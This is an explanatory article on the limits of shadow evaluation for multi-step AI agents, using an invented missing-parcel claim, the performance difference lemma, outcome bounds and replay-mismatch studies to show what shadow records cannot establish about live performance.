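# Counterfactual blindness in shadow evaluation of multi-step AI agents

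## What a shadow run does and what it records

A shadow run is a test in which an AI agent sees real cases and proposes actions that never take effect. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as an order database, a payment system or an email account. Companies use shadow runs before they let an agent handle customers, invoices or support tickets on its own. A human worker keeps doing the job while the agent receives the same cases, and software records what the agent would have done. An agent is live once its actions reach customers and change real systems.

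The method is older than language-model agents. An engineer's blog post, *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), describes software that does all of its work, logs its decisions and then returns a default value as if it were off. Amazon's SageMaker service offers something similar for machine-learning models. It copies live requests to a second model but returns only the first model's responses to the calling application. Hospitals run "silent trials", in which a model's predictions about current patients are hidden from clinicians. Shadow mode is now a product feature for agents. A Microsoft notice, reposted by Tophhie Cloud Blog (2026), announced a shadow mode for the Case Management Agent in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, with general availability on 31 May 2026. In this mode, the agent works on live cases. It identifies what the customer wants, drafts a reply, and proposes changes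 to the case record and a follow-up or resolution. It sends no emails and updates no records, and administrators can compare its proposals with what the human staff did.

### The procedure

In a shadow run, the human worker handles each case as usual. The shadow software gives the agent the information the worker has at that moment, including the customer's message, the order record, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents found by a search. The agent responds with a proposed action, which the software stores and blocks from being executed. Blocking it takes some care, because an agent with working access to the payment system would pay out real refunds. Once the worker has acted, a program or a reviewer compares the two actions.

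The software has to store the proposal when the agent makes it. *Safe Rollout*, a page in GitHub's documentation for agent workflows, advises teams to save predictions at decision time instead of reconstructing them from logs. The software also has to store the agent's inputs, as *The Agent Backfill Problem*, a post on the software-engineering blog tianpan.co, explains. If someone edits a document that the agent retrieved, or the customer's account changes, a rerun a month later is a different experiment, even if it is labeled as the same one.

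The comparison also depends on the worker not seeing the agent's proposal before deciding. Silent trials in medicine ensure this by hiding the predictions from clinicians, but some commercial products do not. Freshworks, a maker of customer-support software, documents a "shadow mode" for its Email AI Agent that sends nothing to customers but adds private notes to the ticket, which human staff can read and use. A worker who reads "refund this order" before deciding is more likely to refund it, so part of any agreement between worker and agent reflects the agent's influence. tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026) uses a separate term, "advisory mode", for arrangements in which people see the model's output as a suggestion.

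A program can make some comparisons, such as whether both actions were refunds of the same amount, but a person or a language model has to judge free text. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey on evaluating agents in general, not only in shadow runs. In it, 74 percent of respondents relied on people to check the outputs and 52 percent used a language model as a judge.

### A missing-parcel claim in six steps

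The running example is a made-up case. A customer writes that a parcel never came, although the courier's tracking page shows it as delivered. The human worker (1) looks up the order, (2) asks the customer for a photo of the place where the courier claims to have left the parcel, (3) receives the photo and compares it with the courier's own, (4) checks that the item is in stock, (5) sends a replacement and (6) confirms this to the customer and closes the case. The agent, in shadow, also looks up the order at step one, but at step two it would have refunded the purchase price.

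| | What happened (human in charge) | What would have happened (agent in charge) |
|---|---|---|
| Action at step 1 | Looks up the order | Looks up the order |
| Action at step 2 | Asks for a photo | Refunds the purchase price |
| Customer's response to step 2 | Sends the photo | Unknown |
| Steps 3 to 6 | Checks photo and stock, sends replacement, closes case | Unknown |
| Outcome | One replacement sent, case closed | Unknown |

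The shadow record does not show whether the refund would have been the better choice. It might have saved an honest customer a chore and the worker several minutes. It might also have gone to a customer whose parcel was with a neighbour, or to one who would have written back to say that she wanted the item instead of the money.

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that chooses an action based on what has happened so far in a case. The worker and the agent each have a policy, even if nobody has written the worker's down. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations, actions and replies in one case, ending in an outcome. The worker's policy and the customer together produced the complete trajectory in the middle column of the table. The right-hand column contains only the beginning of a trajectory.

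The divergence point is the first step at which the agent's proposed action differs from the human's in a way that matters. Here that is step two. Deciding what matters takes judgement: asking for the same photo in different words would not count as a divergence, but a refund clearly does. The agreement rate is the share of steps at which the agent's proposed action matches the human's. It depends on the matching rule, and it gives no credit for a good action that the human did not take. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate apps and websites, identifies this weakness in similar step-by-step scoring.

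"Counterfactual blindness" describes the cells marked "unknown" and is not an established technical term. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A shadow run does not record what would have happened if the human had taken the actions that only the agent proposed. tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (2026) describes the problem as scoring a model against "a counterfactual that the data cannot contain". Collecting more shadow cases does not usually solve it. Ten thousand more claims in which the agent would have refunded and the worker asked for a photo would give a very precise figure for how often the two disagree, but would not include any customer's response to an early refund. The exception is when some workers occasionally refund at step two, because their cases contain real responses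 to that action.

### Three designs

Once the agent proposes an action that the human did not take, the test designer has to decide what the agent sees next. Designers have settled on three approaches, which produce quite different records.

In a stepwise design, the software gives the agent the human's history at every step, regardless of what the agent proposed earlier. It sets the proposed refund aside, shows the agent the worker's request and the customer's photo, and asks for an action at step three. Suppose the agent proposes the same action as the worker at each of the four remaining steps. Its agreement rate is five out of six, or 83 percent, even though the agent would have issued the refund at step two if it were live and might never have reached the other four steps. The proposals up to and including the divergence point indicate what the agent would do if it were in charge. The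 later ones show what it would do if it took over the case from a human at that point, which is useful to a company planning such handovers but doesn't predict how the agent would act alone.

Even before the divergence point, a shadow run doesn't fully match live conditions. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, notes that a history rebuilt from someone else's record may lack the agent's own intermediate reasoning, which would be available to a live agent. The paper's "semi-online" evaluation partly fixes this by adding the agent's reasoning to the history for later steps whenever its action exactly matches the recorded one. When the actions differ, the software falls back on the record. This makes the run more realistic before a divergence but not after it, because the screens still come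 from the recorded path.

A single-decision design asks the agent for one decision per case and compares it with the human's decision or with a later fact. Most medical examples use this design. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment in which a model predicted the length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions. The software hid the predictions from clinicians, and the researchers compared them with the actual stays. A prediction that nobody sees cannot change the length of a stay, so the actual stay is a fair test of it. The same holds for a spam filter or a one-off translation, because the output does not influence the next input, as tianpan.co notes. In business processes, the agent's decision is often compared with the human's verdict instead of a later fact. At the company in *Trace2Policy*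 (2026), human auditors review every case as part of their normal work, so they supply the right answers at no extra labelling cost. However, the agent's output serves as a "reference answer" there, so the auditors' verdicts are independent only if they reach them before reading it.

A single-decision record can show how accurate a prediction was, but not the effect of acting on it. A project in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) used a model to list 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing process for rental assistance carried on unchanged. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services. That figure measures how well the model finds people at risk, not whether rental assistance would have kept those 22 housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to test whether assistance helps. In a single-decision run of the parcel case, the agent would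 choose at the outset whether to refund, replace or refuse, and its answer would be compared with the worker's eventual decision to send a replacement. The run would record nothing about how the agent gathers evidence or what a refund would have led to.

A free-running design lets the agent carry on alone, with placeholder results replacing the effects of its actions. zofiQ's *ConnectWise Agents Testing* (2026), the documentation of a product for IT support desks, describes an agent that runs on real tickets exactly as it would in production, except that it writes nothing back to the ticketing system. In GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the workflow also runs in full, but the software shows a preview of each write instead of performing it.

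Unlike the stepwise record, the free-running record shows a sequence of actions in which each follows from the agent's own earlier ones, so a reviewer can read the plan from start to finish. In the parcel case, the agent calls the refund tool, receives a stand-in message that the refund went through, and drafts a note telling the customer to expect the money. But from the refund onwards, the agent is reacting to text that an engineer wrote. A real payment system might have rejected the refund because the card had expired, forcing the agent to find another plan. If the agent checks the order again, the real database still shows no refund, and the agent may try to issue a second one, an error caused by the test itself. If the agent asks the customer a question, the run has to stop or continue with an invented reply. The design is therefore more informative for some tasks than for others. It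 loses almost no information when an agent only reads a ticket and assigns it a category, but an agent that negotiates with a customer soon has no real responses to work from.

### Open loop, closed loop and other uses of the words

Research on self-driving cars has standard terms for this difference. In open-loop evaluation, the system's actions do not affect its next input. A planner proposes a path for each recorded road scene, but the recorded car always follows the human driver's path. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner steers, in a simulator or on a road, and must handle the situations its steering leads to. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, explain the contrast through the state distribution, meaning how often each situation arises under a given policy. Open-loop tests score a policy on the situations that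 the expert's driving produces, while closed-loop tests score it on those that its own driving produces. According to the survey, replaying driving logs measures how faithfully a system imitates the expert, quickly and on a large scale, but cannot establish on its own whether the system recovers from a deviation or whether a different safe path would have been preferable.

By this standard, all three shadow designs are open-loop. A free-running agent sees its own earlier actions, but neither the customer nor the company's systems respond to them. A stepwise shadow run closely resembles replay, which tests an agent on recorded cases whose later turns stay fixed whatever the agent does. The main difference is that in a shadow run the case is still in progress.

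Terminology varies. Papers on agents that operate computers and phones tend to write "offline" and "online". *UI-TARS* (2025), for example, uses "offline" for scoring individual steps in a static setting and "online" for scoring whole tasks in an interactive one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies "open-loop" to an agent that fixes its entire plan at the start and ignores all feedback, so the term describes the agent rather than the test. GitHub's documentation is the most likely to confuse readers, because it uses "shadow evaluation" for a workflow that makes real writes to a safe target outside production, so that a team can check permissions, duplicate handling and the objects that the workflow creates. GitHub's term "staged" is much closer to a shadow run in the sense used above. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals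 deploy AI, cites a 2026 survey of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found widely varying terms and no formal guidance.

### What shadow runs do well

The main strength of a shadow run is that its inputs are real and current. Test sets go stale, and the people who assemble them leave out the half-finished messages, wrong order numbers and odd attachments that customers send. *The silent trial* shows how much worse a model can perform on current inputs. The model predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. On earlier data it had an AUC of 0.90, where AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen obstructed case above an unobstructed one. In the silent trial on new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers traced the drop to a different mix of ages, a different balance of left and right kidneys and a change in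 image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Clinicians never saw the failing predictions, so they didn't base any treatment decisions on them.

Shadow runs expose engineering faults in the same way. tianpan.co's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, a sharp critique of the method, grants that they quickly catch a model that crashes on an unforeseen kind of request, returns output in the wrong format or runs into a provider's rate limits. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, adds missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations to a human, and correction work that employees have been doing unnoticed. A shadow run also records the number of model calls, their price and the time each took. For a single-decision agent, these figures are close to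 the live ones. For an agent that holds conversations, they are a rougher guide, because live conversations may be longer or shorter than the ones the human had.

Shadow runs also expose single decisions that a reviewer can recognise as wrong without knowing what would have happened next. An agent that quotes another customer's address, promises a delivery date that appears nowhere in the order record or refunds more than the item cost has made an error, whatever the customer would have replied. The refund at step two of the parcel claim is an error of this kind if company policy requires a photo first. If policy leaves the choice open, the reviewer needs to know what customers do after an early refund to judge whether it was a mistake.

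## What shadow results can establish about live performance

Whether one early refund was a mistake depends on what customers do next. The same uncertainty arises at every step where the agent acts differently from the worker. It is also unclear how often the agent, working alone, would reach each situation. The performance difference lemma combines both unknowns in one equation. It comes from reinforcement learning, the field that studies how programs learn to act over many steps. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) contains one of the first statements of the lemma.

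### The performance difference lemma

A case scores 1 if it ends well and 0 if it does not, and a "situation" is everything that has happened in the case so far. The worker's value in a situation, V, is the probability that the case ends well if the worker handles it from there. Q is the probability that it ends well if someone else takes one action and then hands the case back to the worker. The difference, A = Q − V, is the advantage of that action. It is positive if the action is better than what the worker would have done, negative if it is worse, and zero if the worker always takes that same action in that situation.

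For cases of T steps, the lemma is:

$$J_{\text{agent}} - J_{\text{human}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim \text{agent}}\left[A_{\text{human}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

J is a policy's success rate over all cases, so the left-hand side is the gap between the agent's success rate and the worker's, which a company wants to know before the agent goes live. On the right-hand side, s is the situation at step t and a is the action. E is an average over the situations the agent would reach if it were in charge, weighted by how often it would reach them. The brackets contain the advantage of the agent's action, which is how much better or worse it is than the worker's. The gap is therefore the sum of these advantages over the situations the agent would reach.

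Kakade and Langford state the lemma for processes with no fixed end, in which later steps count for less. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) notes that versions for a fixed number of steps are now common. *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (2023) proves a version for policies that carry memory between steps, as workers and agents do.

The lemma can be explained by following one case with the agent live. Before each step, there is some probability that the case would end well if the worker took over at that moment. This probability starts as the worker's own chance of success on the case and ends as the outcome, 1 or 0. Each action by the agent and each reply from the customer shifts it, and the average shift at a step is the advantage of the agent's action. The shifts add up to the last value minus the first, because the values in between cancel.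 Averaged over all cases, this difference is the agent's success rate minus the worker's. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows the same cancellation in a few lines of algebra.

Some invented numbers for the missing-parcel claim illustrate the lemma. The worker successfully resolves 90 percent of such claims. If the agent refunds at step two and the worker then takes over, 84 percent end well, so the refund has an advantage of −0.06. After a third of the refunds, the customer replies that she wants the item, not the money. The worker would rescue 60 percent of those cases, but the agent treats the claim as settled, closes the case and rescues none. Closing the case therefore has an advantage of −0.60, and because this situation arises a third of the time, it contributes −0.20. In the other cases, the agent does what the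 worker would do. The total is −0.26, which lowers the success rate from the worker's 90 percent to 64 percent when the agent runs live.

A shadow run cannot produce any of these figures for the agent, because the worker asked for a photo every time. At the divergence point, the record includes the situation but not the result of the agent's action, so the −0.06 is missing. After that point, the record includes neither the situations the agent would have faced nor the results of its actions, so the −0.60 and the one-third are missing too.

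Expert review of the proposals only partly helps. Even if reviewers could assign the exact advantage to every proposal in a stepwise run, their total would be less than a quarter of the true gap. They would give the refund −0.06. They would give the later steps zero, because at those steps the software shows the agent the worker's history and the agent proposes what the worker did. Kakade and Langford call the average advantage of a new policy's actions in the old policy's situations the "policy advantage", and they call the difference between this and what the lemma requires a "measure mismatch".

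The policy advantage can be used to estimate how performance changes when the agent takes only a small, randomly chosen share of the steps and the worker takes the rest. The change is roughly proportional to that share times the policy advantage, with an error that grows with the square of the share. A perfectly reviewed shadow run could therefore be used to predict the effect of letting the agent take one step in fifty. Kakade and Langford warn that when the agent takes every step, performance could degrade significantly even if the policy advantage is positive.

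The lemma holds for any two policies, so an analyst can also swap the roles of the agent and the worker. The average is then over the worker's situations, which the record contains. But the advantage now compares the worker's action with letting the agent finish the case, and the agent never finishes a case in a shadow run.

### Bounds from fully matched cases

A shadow record contains usable outcomes for cases in which the agent's proposal matched the worker's action at every step. A live agent would have taken the same action and received the same reply at each step, and so reached the same ending. This assumes that the matches are real and that customers respond the same way whoever acts.

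Let m be the share of fully matched cases and s the success rate among them. In the remaining cases, the live agent might always fail or always succeed. Its live success rate L therefore satisfies

$$ms \;\le\; L \;\le\; ms + (1-m)$$

and the distance between the two bounds is simply the share of cases with a divergence.

Statisticians have long bounded uncertain results by filling in missing outcomes with the worst and then the best possible value. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried this on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were so conservative, and Charles Manski brought it to causal questions in 1990. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) applies it to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from records produced by another. The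 paper splits the new policy's performance into a part the records determine and a part they don't, and bounds only the second part. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses the same bounds to judge alternative ways of matching reviewers to papers, filling in each missing outcome with the lowest and then the highest score the review form allows.

Suppose that claims take ten steps and that the agent agrees with the worker at 95 percent of steps, independently from one step to the next. The share of fully matched cases is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. If 90 percent of those end well, they supply successes in 54 percent of all cases. The other 40 percent of cases could go either way, so live success lies between about 54 and 94 percent. Longer cases widen the range quickly:

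| Steps per case | Fully matched cases | Lowest possible live success | Highest possible live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 54% | 94% |
| 20 | 36% | 32% | 96% |
| 50 | 8% | 7% | 99% |

In fifty-step cases, 95 percent agreement barely narrows the range of possible live success rates. To narrow that range to ten percentage points, the agent would have to match the worker at about 99.0 percent of steps in ten-step cases, 99.5 percent in twenty-step cases and 99.8 percent in fifty-step cases.

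A larger shadow run reduces the sampling error but not the 40-point gap between the bounds. For the lower bound, the sampling error is about three points either way with 1,000 ten-step cases and about 0.3 points with 100,000.

A company should count the fully matched cases in its record instead of calculating their share from the agreement rate, because divergences may cluster. With ten steps per case and 95 percent agreement across all steps, 50 percent of cases fully match if the other half contain one divergence each. But 95 percent fully match if the agent diverges at every step of 5 percent of cases and nowhere else. With divergences clustered this way and the same 90 percent success among matched cases, live success would be between 85.5 and 90.5 percent.

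The unmatched cases may be harder, or the worker may have known something that the agent did not, perhaps from a phone call, so assuming that the agent would also succeed in 90 percent of them is not a safe way to close the gap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the problem of unrecorded information in comparisons of algorithms with human decision-makers such as judges. When the human may have relied on such information, it provides only a range of possible values, and only for some ways of scoring errors. It provides single estimates only under further assumptions, one of which is that the human did not rely on unrecorded information. The bounds for fully matched cases need no assumption about the worker's reasons, because identical actions lead to the same ending whatever those reasons were.

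The range of possible live success rates for the agent always includes the worker's rate, because the two have the same results in matched cases and the worker succeeds in some share of the others. Suppose 60 percent of cases match fully and 90 percent of those succeed. The agent's live success rate could then be anywhere from 54 to 94 percent. If the worker's overall rate is 85 percent, the agent could be up to 31 points worse or up to 9 points better. These bounds alone can therefore never show that either is better, but they can sometimes show whether the agent meets a fixed standard. If 90 percent of cases match fully but only 70 percent of those succeed, live success is at most 73 percent, and a company that requires 80 percent can reject the agent without more testing.

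Reviewers can narrow the range by examining the first divergence in each case, because the live agent would have reached it. Suppose that in 10 percent of all cases the first divergence is an error that no later step could repair, such as sending another customer's address. Those cases are certain to fail, so the upper bound for ten steps falls from 94 to 84 percent. Later divergences cannot be used this way, because the live agent might never have reached them.

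Some divergences are improvements, and most are not certain to be failures. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a small language model that decides which caregivers to include in an outreach for home-care work. The model disagreed with the production system on 77 of 880 decisions. A professional scheduler, who did not know which system had made which decision, sided with the small model in 48 of the 77. The scheduler also reviewed a sample of decisions on which the two systems agreed. Measured against the scheduler's judgements, the small model wrongly rejected fewer caregivers than the production system (2 percent versus 10) but wrongly approved more (27 percent versus 20). The comparison with the production system had not revealed this higher rate of wrong approvals. These are an expert's opinions of single decisions and do not show how the outreaches turned out, but they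 are a good reason not to count every disagreement as an error.

Khan and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. If some workers refunded certain claims early, the results limit the plausible outcomes of an early refund on slightly different claims. The analyst has to define similarity and set how quickly outcomes may change as cases become less alike, and can vary that setting to see how much the conclusion depends on it. On two partly simulated datasets, the bounds were valid and tighter than those without the assumption. The method covers one decision per case, so it does not apply directly to a ten-step claim.

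### When the assumptions fail

If the matching rule is too strict and treats two wordings of the same request as a divergence, the bounds become wider but remain correct. A rule that is too lenient is more dangerous because it can make them wrong. If one in a hundred steps counted as matches is really a divergence, then over ten steps almost 10 percent of the supposedly matched cases contain at least one hidden divergence, and their live outcomes are unknown. Accounting for those cases changes the range from 54–94 percent to 48 to more than 99 percent.

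Language-model judges can miss things that people notice. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of whether workplace agents reveal sensitive information, such a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 88 percent of instances. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, it missed a use of sensitive information that people had noticed. Comparing two actions is a different task, but a judge that missed differences between them in the same way would inflate the share of matched cases. Some teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* send the judge's low-confidence outputs to experts and also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Checking a random sample of apparent matches would likewise give an estimate of how many are false.

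The assumption about customers is harder to check, because every customer in a shadow run is dealing with a human. Suppose some customers give up once they notice a program is answering, so that success in the otherwise matched cases falls from 90 to 60 percent. If the agent also succeeds in 30 percent of the other cases, its live success rate is 48 percent, below the supposed minimum of 54. The upper bound can also fail if customers cooperate more readily with a program than with a person. If a company has reason to believe that success in matched cases would shift by at most five points, each bound moves outward by three points, to 51 and 97 percent. Without such a limit, the shadow record is compatible with every live success rate from 0 to 100 percent.

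### When a shadow run is enough

Shadow evidence can establish the live performance of an agent that sorts incoming documents into invoices, contracts and complaints. The agent makes one decision per document and, as with the predicted hospital stays, its proposal cannot change the right answer. Someone can check that answer later and score the proposal against it, even where the worker chose differently. Both gaps in the lemma disappear because the agent and the worker face the same documents, with no earlier step at which they could diverge, and the right answer determines the score of every possible action.

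*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls targets that a decision cannot change "decision-independent" and those it can change "decision-dependent". *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* makes a similar distinction in online retail. Predicting a product's category from its title and photo is decision-independent, but recommending the product is not, because the recommendation affects what the customer looks at and buys. Comparing new recommendations with past purchases therefore only measures how well they fit the old data.

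The distinction also applies to single steps in longer cases. In the parcel claim, a shadow run can establish how often the agent reads the order number correctly or recognises that the courier's page shows a delivery, but not whether asking for a photo was the better choice.

The recorded answer may be wrong even when the target is decision-independent. If the only label for a document is the folder in which a clerk filed it, the shadow run measures agreement with the clerk. Guerdan and colleagues point out that such measurement error affects both decision-dependent and decision-independent targets. The other problems they describe, including hidden reasons behind past decisions, arise only when the decision can affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it.

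Some outcomes appear only after one of the possible decisions. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates how likely an outcome is among people a human has already selected, rather than in general. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants.

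Suppose a loan officer approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them default. An agent in shadow would have approved 650 of the 700, including 26 of the defaulters, and another 100 people whom the officer refused. Of the 50 people whom only the agent would have refused, 14 defaulted, a far higher rate than among the other 650. There is no repayment data on the 100 whom only the agent would have approved, so the agent's default rate could be anything from 3.5 percent, if all of them had repaid, to 16.8 percent, if none had, compared with the officer's 5.7 percent. A shadow run can therefore test an agent that approves only applicants the officer also approved, provided that repayment does not depend on who approved the loan, but not one that also approves people the officer refused.

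### A shadow run that could not measure savings

Even cost can depend on actions that never took effect. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026), a technical report from Tencent, presents a controller that recommends settings for each turn a language-model agent takes. The settings determine how much of the earlier conversation to keep, how detailed to make the prompt and how freely the agent may use tools. The aim is to use fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, without losing quality.

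One of Wang's tests was a passive shadow check, in which the software logged recommended settings but left the existing ones in force. The logs also recorded a coarse task category, whether the system fell back on a default, and sometimes an indirect measure of quality. They showed that the recommendations stayed within the configured limits, that the logging ran without intentionally affecting the agent's work, and that fallbacks depended on the software environment. But Wang concludes that the logs "cannot estimate realized savings", because nobody applied the recommendations and the logs did not include actual token use.

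Wang says such logs should include actual token use, response time, the number of tool calls and a suitable measure of task success. Adding these fields would help, but token counts from a shadow run would still describe only the existing settings. Calculating a saving also requires knowing how many tokens the recommended settings would have used. Wang also notes that the logs lack the existing policy's action probabilities, which reweighting methods require.

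The report's main evidence on savings comes from a separate experiment, covering 300 turns across five strategies, in which the settings took effect. One version of the controller averaged 581 tokens per turn, 17.4 percent fewer than the 704 used by a cautious baseline. Their quality scores were 0.894 and 0.899, respectively. The difference was not statistically significant, but Wang does not treat this as proof of equal quality.

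Wang also ran the controller on past interactions and used a model to estimate its token use. The estimated saving was at first 47.2 percent, but the controller allowed too little tool use in 64.1 percent of the coding tasks that needed it. A correction reduced that share to 1.0 percent and the estimated saving to 34.9 percent. Wang treats the replay as a way to find risks and does not offer the estimated savings as evidence of live savings.

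## Recorded replies that do not fit the agent's actions

In the missing-parcel claim, the customer's next message after step two is a photo of her doorstep, which the worker had asked for. If the agent had been live, it would have refunded the purchase price at that point and asked for nothing, so she would have had no reason to send a photo. An evaluator who wants to test steps three to six has no other message to use.

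*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem a "policy mismatch", because the recorded user was responding to one policy and the test uses her replies to score another. One example comes from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations about restaurants, taxis and other bookings. A user asks for a taxi, and the system under test sensibly asks where she will be leaving from, but the recorded reply answers a different question, saying that she wants to arrive by 12:45.

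### Two ways to go on after the divergence

The evaluator can restore the human worker's turn, as in the stepwise design. Every reply then fits the turn before it, but the later proposals show only how the agent would continue from the worker's actions, not what it would do after its own refund.

The evaluator can also keep the agent's turn and follow it with the recorded reply. In the resulting history, the customer reports a missing parcel, the agent refunds her and tells her so, and she responds with a photo of her doorstep. The agent might thank her, treat the photo as new evidence and reopen the claim, or ask what the photo is for. Its choice shows how it handles a nonsensical reply that few live customers would send. The recorded reply fits better when the agent's action is closer to the recorded one. If the agent had asked for a photo and the time of the last delivery attempt, the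 recorded photo would meet one of its two requests.

*Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "pseudo-dialogue" for a conversation that combines recorded user turns with newly generated replies, and describes scoring these as the default way to evaluate booking assistants at the time. Cheng and colleagues measured how well the recorded turns and new replies fit together by training a classifier to detect whether neighbouring turns belong to the same conversation. Pseudo-dialogues scored about 83 out of 100, compared with 93 for the original human conversations and 96 to 97 for conversations with a simulated user who reacted to the system. The classifier probably gives higher scores to common phrasing, so the simulated conversations were not necessarily more coherent than the human ones.

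Some researchers avoid the choice by making the model follow the record. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study that traces which earlier turns influenced a model's output, copies the user's turns and the tool results from recorded conversations and has a model write new assistant turns. The record determines whether each new turn is a tool call or a message. At 16.4 to 20.2 percent of assistant turns, every candidate the model produced was of the wrong type, and the software had to add an instruction for that turn. Typically, the model had called a tool where the recorded assistant asked the user for missing information. The agent in the parcel claim does the same when it refunds instead of asking for a photo. The instruction suits a study of influence, but in an evaluation it would override the decision under test. The percentages exclude differences within a type, such as a refund instead of a replacement.

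The mismatch is avoidable when policies differ only in the questions they ask. *Data Collection for Interactive Learning through the Dialog* (2016) describes a dataset in which people supplied all the information that any policy might request. During a test, the software reveals only what the policy asks for. Similarly, a company handling parcel claims could have workers ask every customer for a photo, the names of neighbours who might have the parcel, and whether they prefer a refund or a replacement. The record would then cover agents that ask different questions, though customers would have to answer some unnecessary ones. It would still not cover the agent that refunds at step two, because workers cannot record a customer's reaction to a refund the customer has not received.

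### Better agents marked down, worse agents carried

The bias can favour or penalise an agent, as in two more invented examples. The first agent asks at step two whether a neighbour has taken the parcel in. If a neighbour has it in one claim out of five, the agent would close those claims without sending anything when run live. The second agent sends a replacement at step two without looking for evidence. In a stepwise run, both agents diverge from the worker at step two. The software restores the request for a photo, and both agents then compare the photo, check the stock, send the replacement and close the case, as the worker did.

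Each agent scores five out of six, or 83 percent, the same as the agent that refunds. The first agent loses a point for asking a better question than the worker did, and gets no credit for the replacements it would have saved. The second gets credit for inspecting a photo it would never have requested.

Keeping the agents' own turns does not remove the bias. The first agent asks about neighbours, receives a photo instead of an answer and has to ask again. A judge may mark it down for repeating itself. The second agent receives a photo it did not request. If the photo shows a parcel behind a flowerpot, this agent may cancel the replacement because of evidence it would not have had in live use.

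In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model benefits from good turns it did not write when it plays a character in conversation with a user. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds, kept every user turn and plot event, and rewrote the character's turns in two ways, once in specific, natural language and once in generic, repetitive language. Four models each wrote a reply at 20 points in every conversation, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 5. Replies averaged 4.64 after the well-written histories and 4.30 after the degraded ones.

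The models wrote better replies after good histories, and their higher scores were not just due to the judge being impressed by the histories. Zhu and colleagues checked this by showing the judge the same replies with the histories swapped. A good history lowered the replies' average score by 0.16, perhaps because weak replies looked worse beside it.

The good histories also made the models harder to tell apart. The best of the four models led the worst by 0.84 points after the degraded histories, but by only 0.37 after the good ones. The weakest model gained 0.57 from a good history and the strongest only 0.10. If the same holds for customer service, a shadow run alongside a skilled worker would hide some of the difference between a strong agent and a weak one. Five role-playing conversations are weak evidence for that, and the rewrites changed only the style of the history, whereas a skilled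 worker's turns also add facts, such as the contents of the photo.

Some evidence suggests that recorded replies can also lower agents' scores. Cheng and colleagues tested three booking systems on recorded user turns and again with a simulated user who responded to them. All three completed more bookings with the simulated user. The system that scored best on recorded turns rose from 85.4 to 91.0 percent, but another overtook it, rising from 82.8 to 92.0 percent. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower scores on recorded turns to the mismatch between those turns and the systems' actions, though a simulated user may also be easier to serve than a real one.

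*Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) tested models that answer a series of questions, using both recorded conversations and conversations between the models and people. In the usual automatic test, the model sees the recorded conversation, including the human's correct answers to earlier questions. GraphFlow did much better than BERT in this test but worse in conversation with people. Two other models scored 65.4 and 67.7 on recorded conversations, a significant gap, but people judged 87.8 and 87.9 percent of their answers correct. The two scales differ, so only the models' order and relative closeness can be compared.

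### Verdicts that follow a borrowed conversation

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions of the bias with language models. In its 490 scenarios, a user's requirements change or accumulate during a conversation. In one, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees asks about working with a nearby coffee shop. She later adds daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model must point out that the bakery cannot manage all this.

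A program plays the user and responds to the tested model. After each reply, a language model records what the tested model asked, got right and missed. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact, and a language model puts the move into words. At the end, another language model extracts evidence from the final reply, and fixed rules determine whether the reply passes. Nine models had pass rates between 42.9 and 59.6 percent on the current scenarios.

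The comparison of test methods used an earlier version of the scenarios and a different group of models, so its pass rates are not comparable with those figures. It covered the same 200 matched cases under four methods:

| Test method | Passed |
|---|---|
| Simulated user reacts to the model | 36.5% |
| Software replays frozen user turns | 35.0% |
| Model receives a finished conversation and writes only the last reply | 32.5% |
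| User's facts arrive through fixed templates, whatever the model replies | 43.5% |

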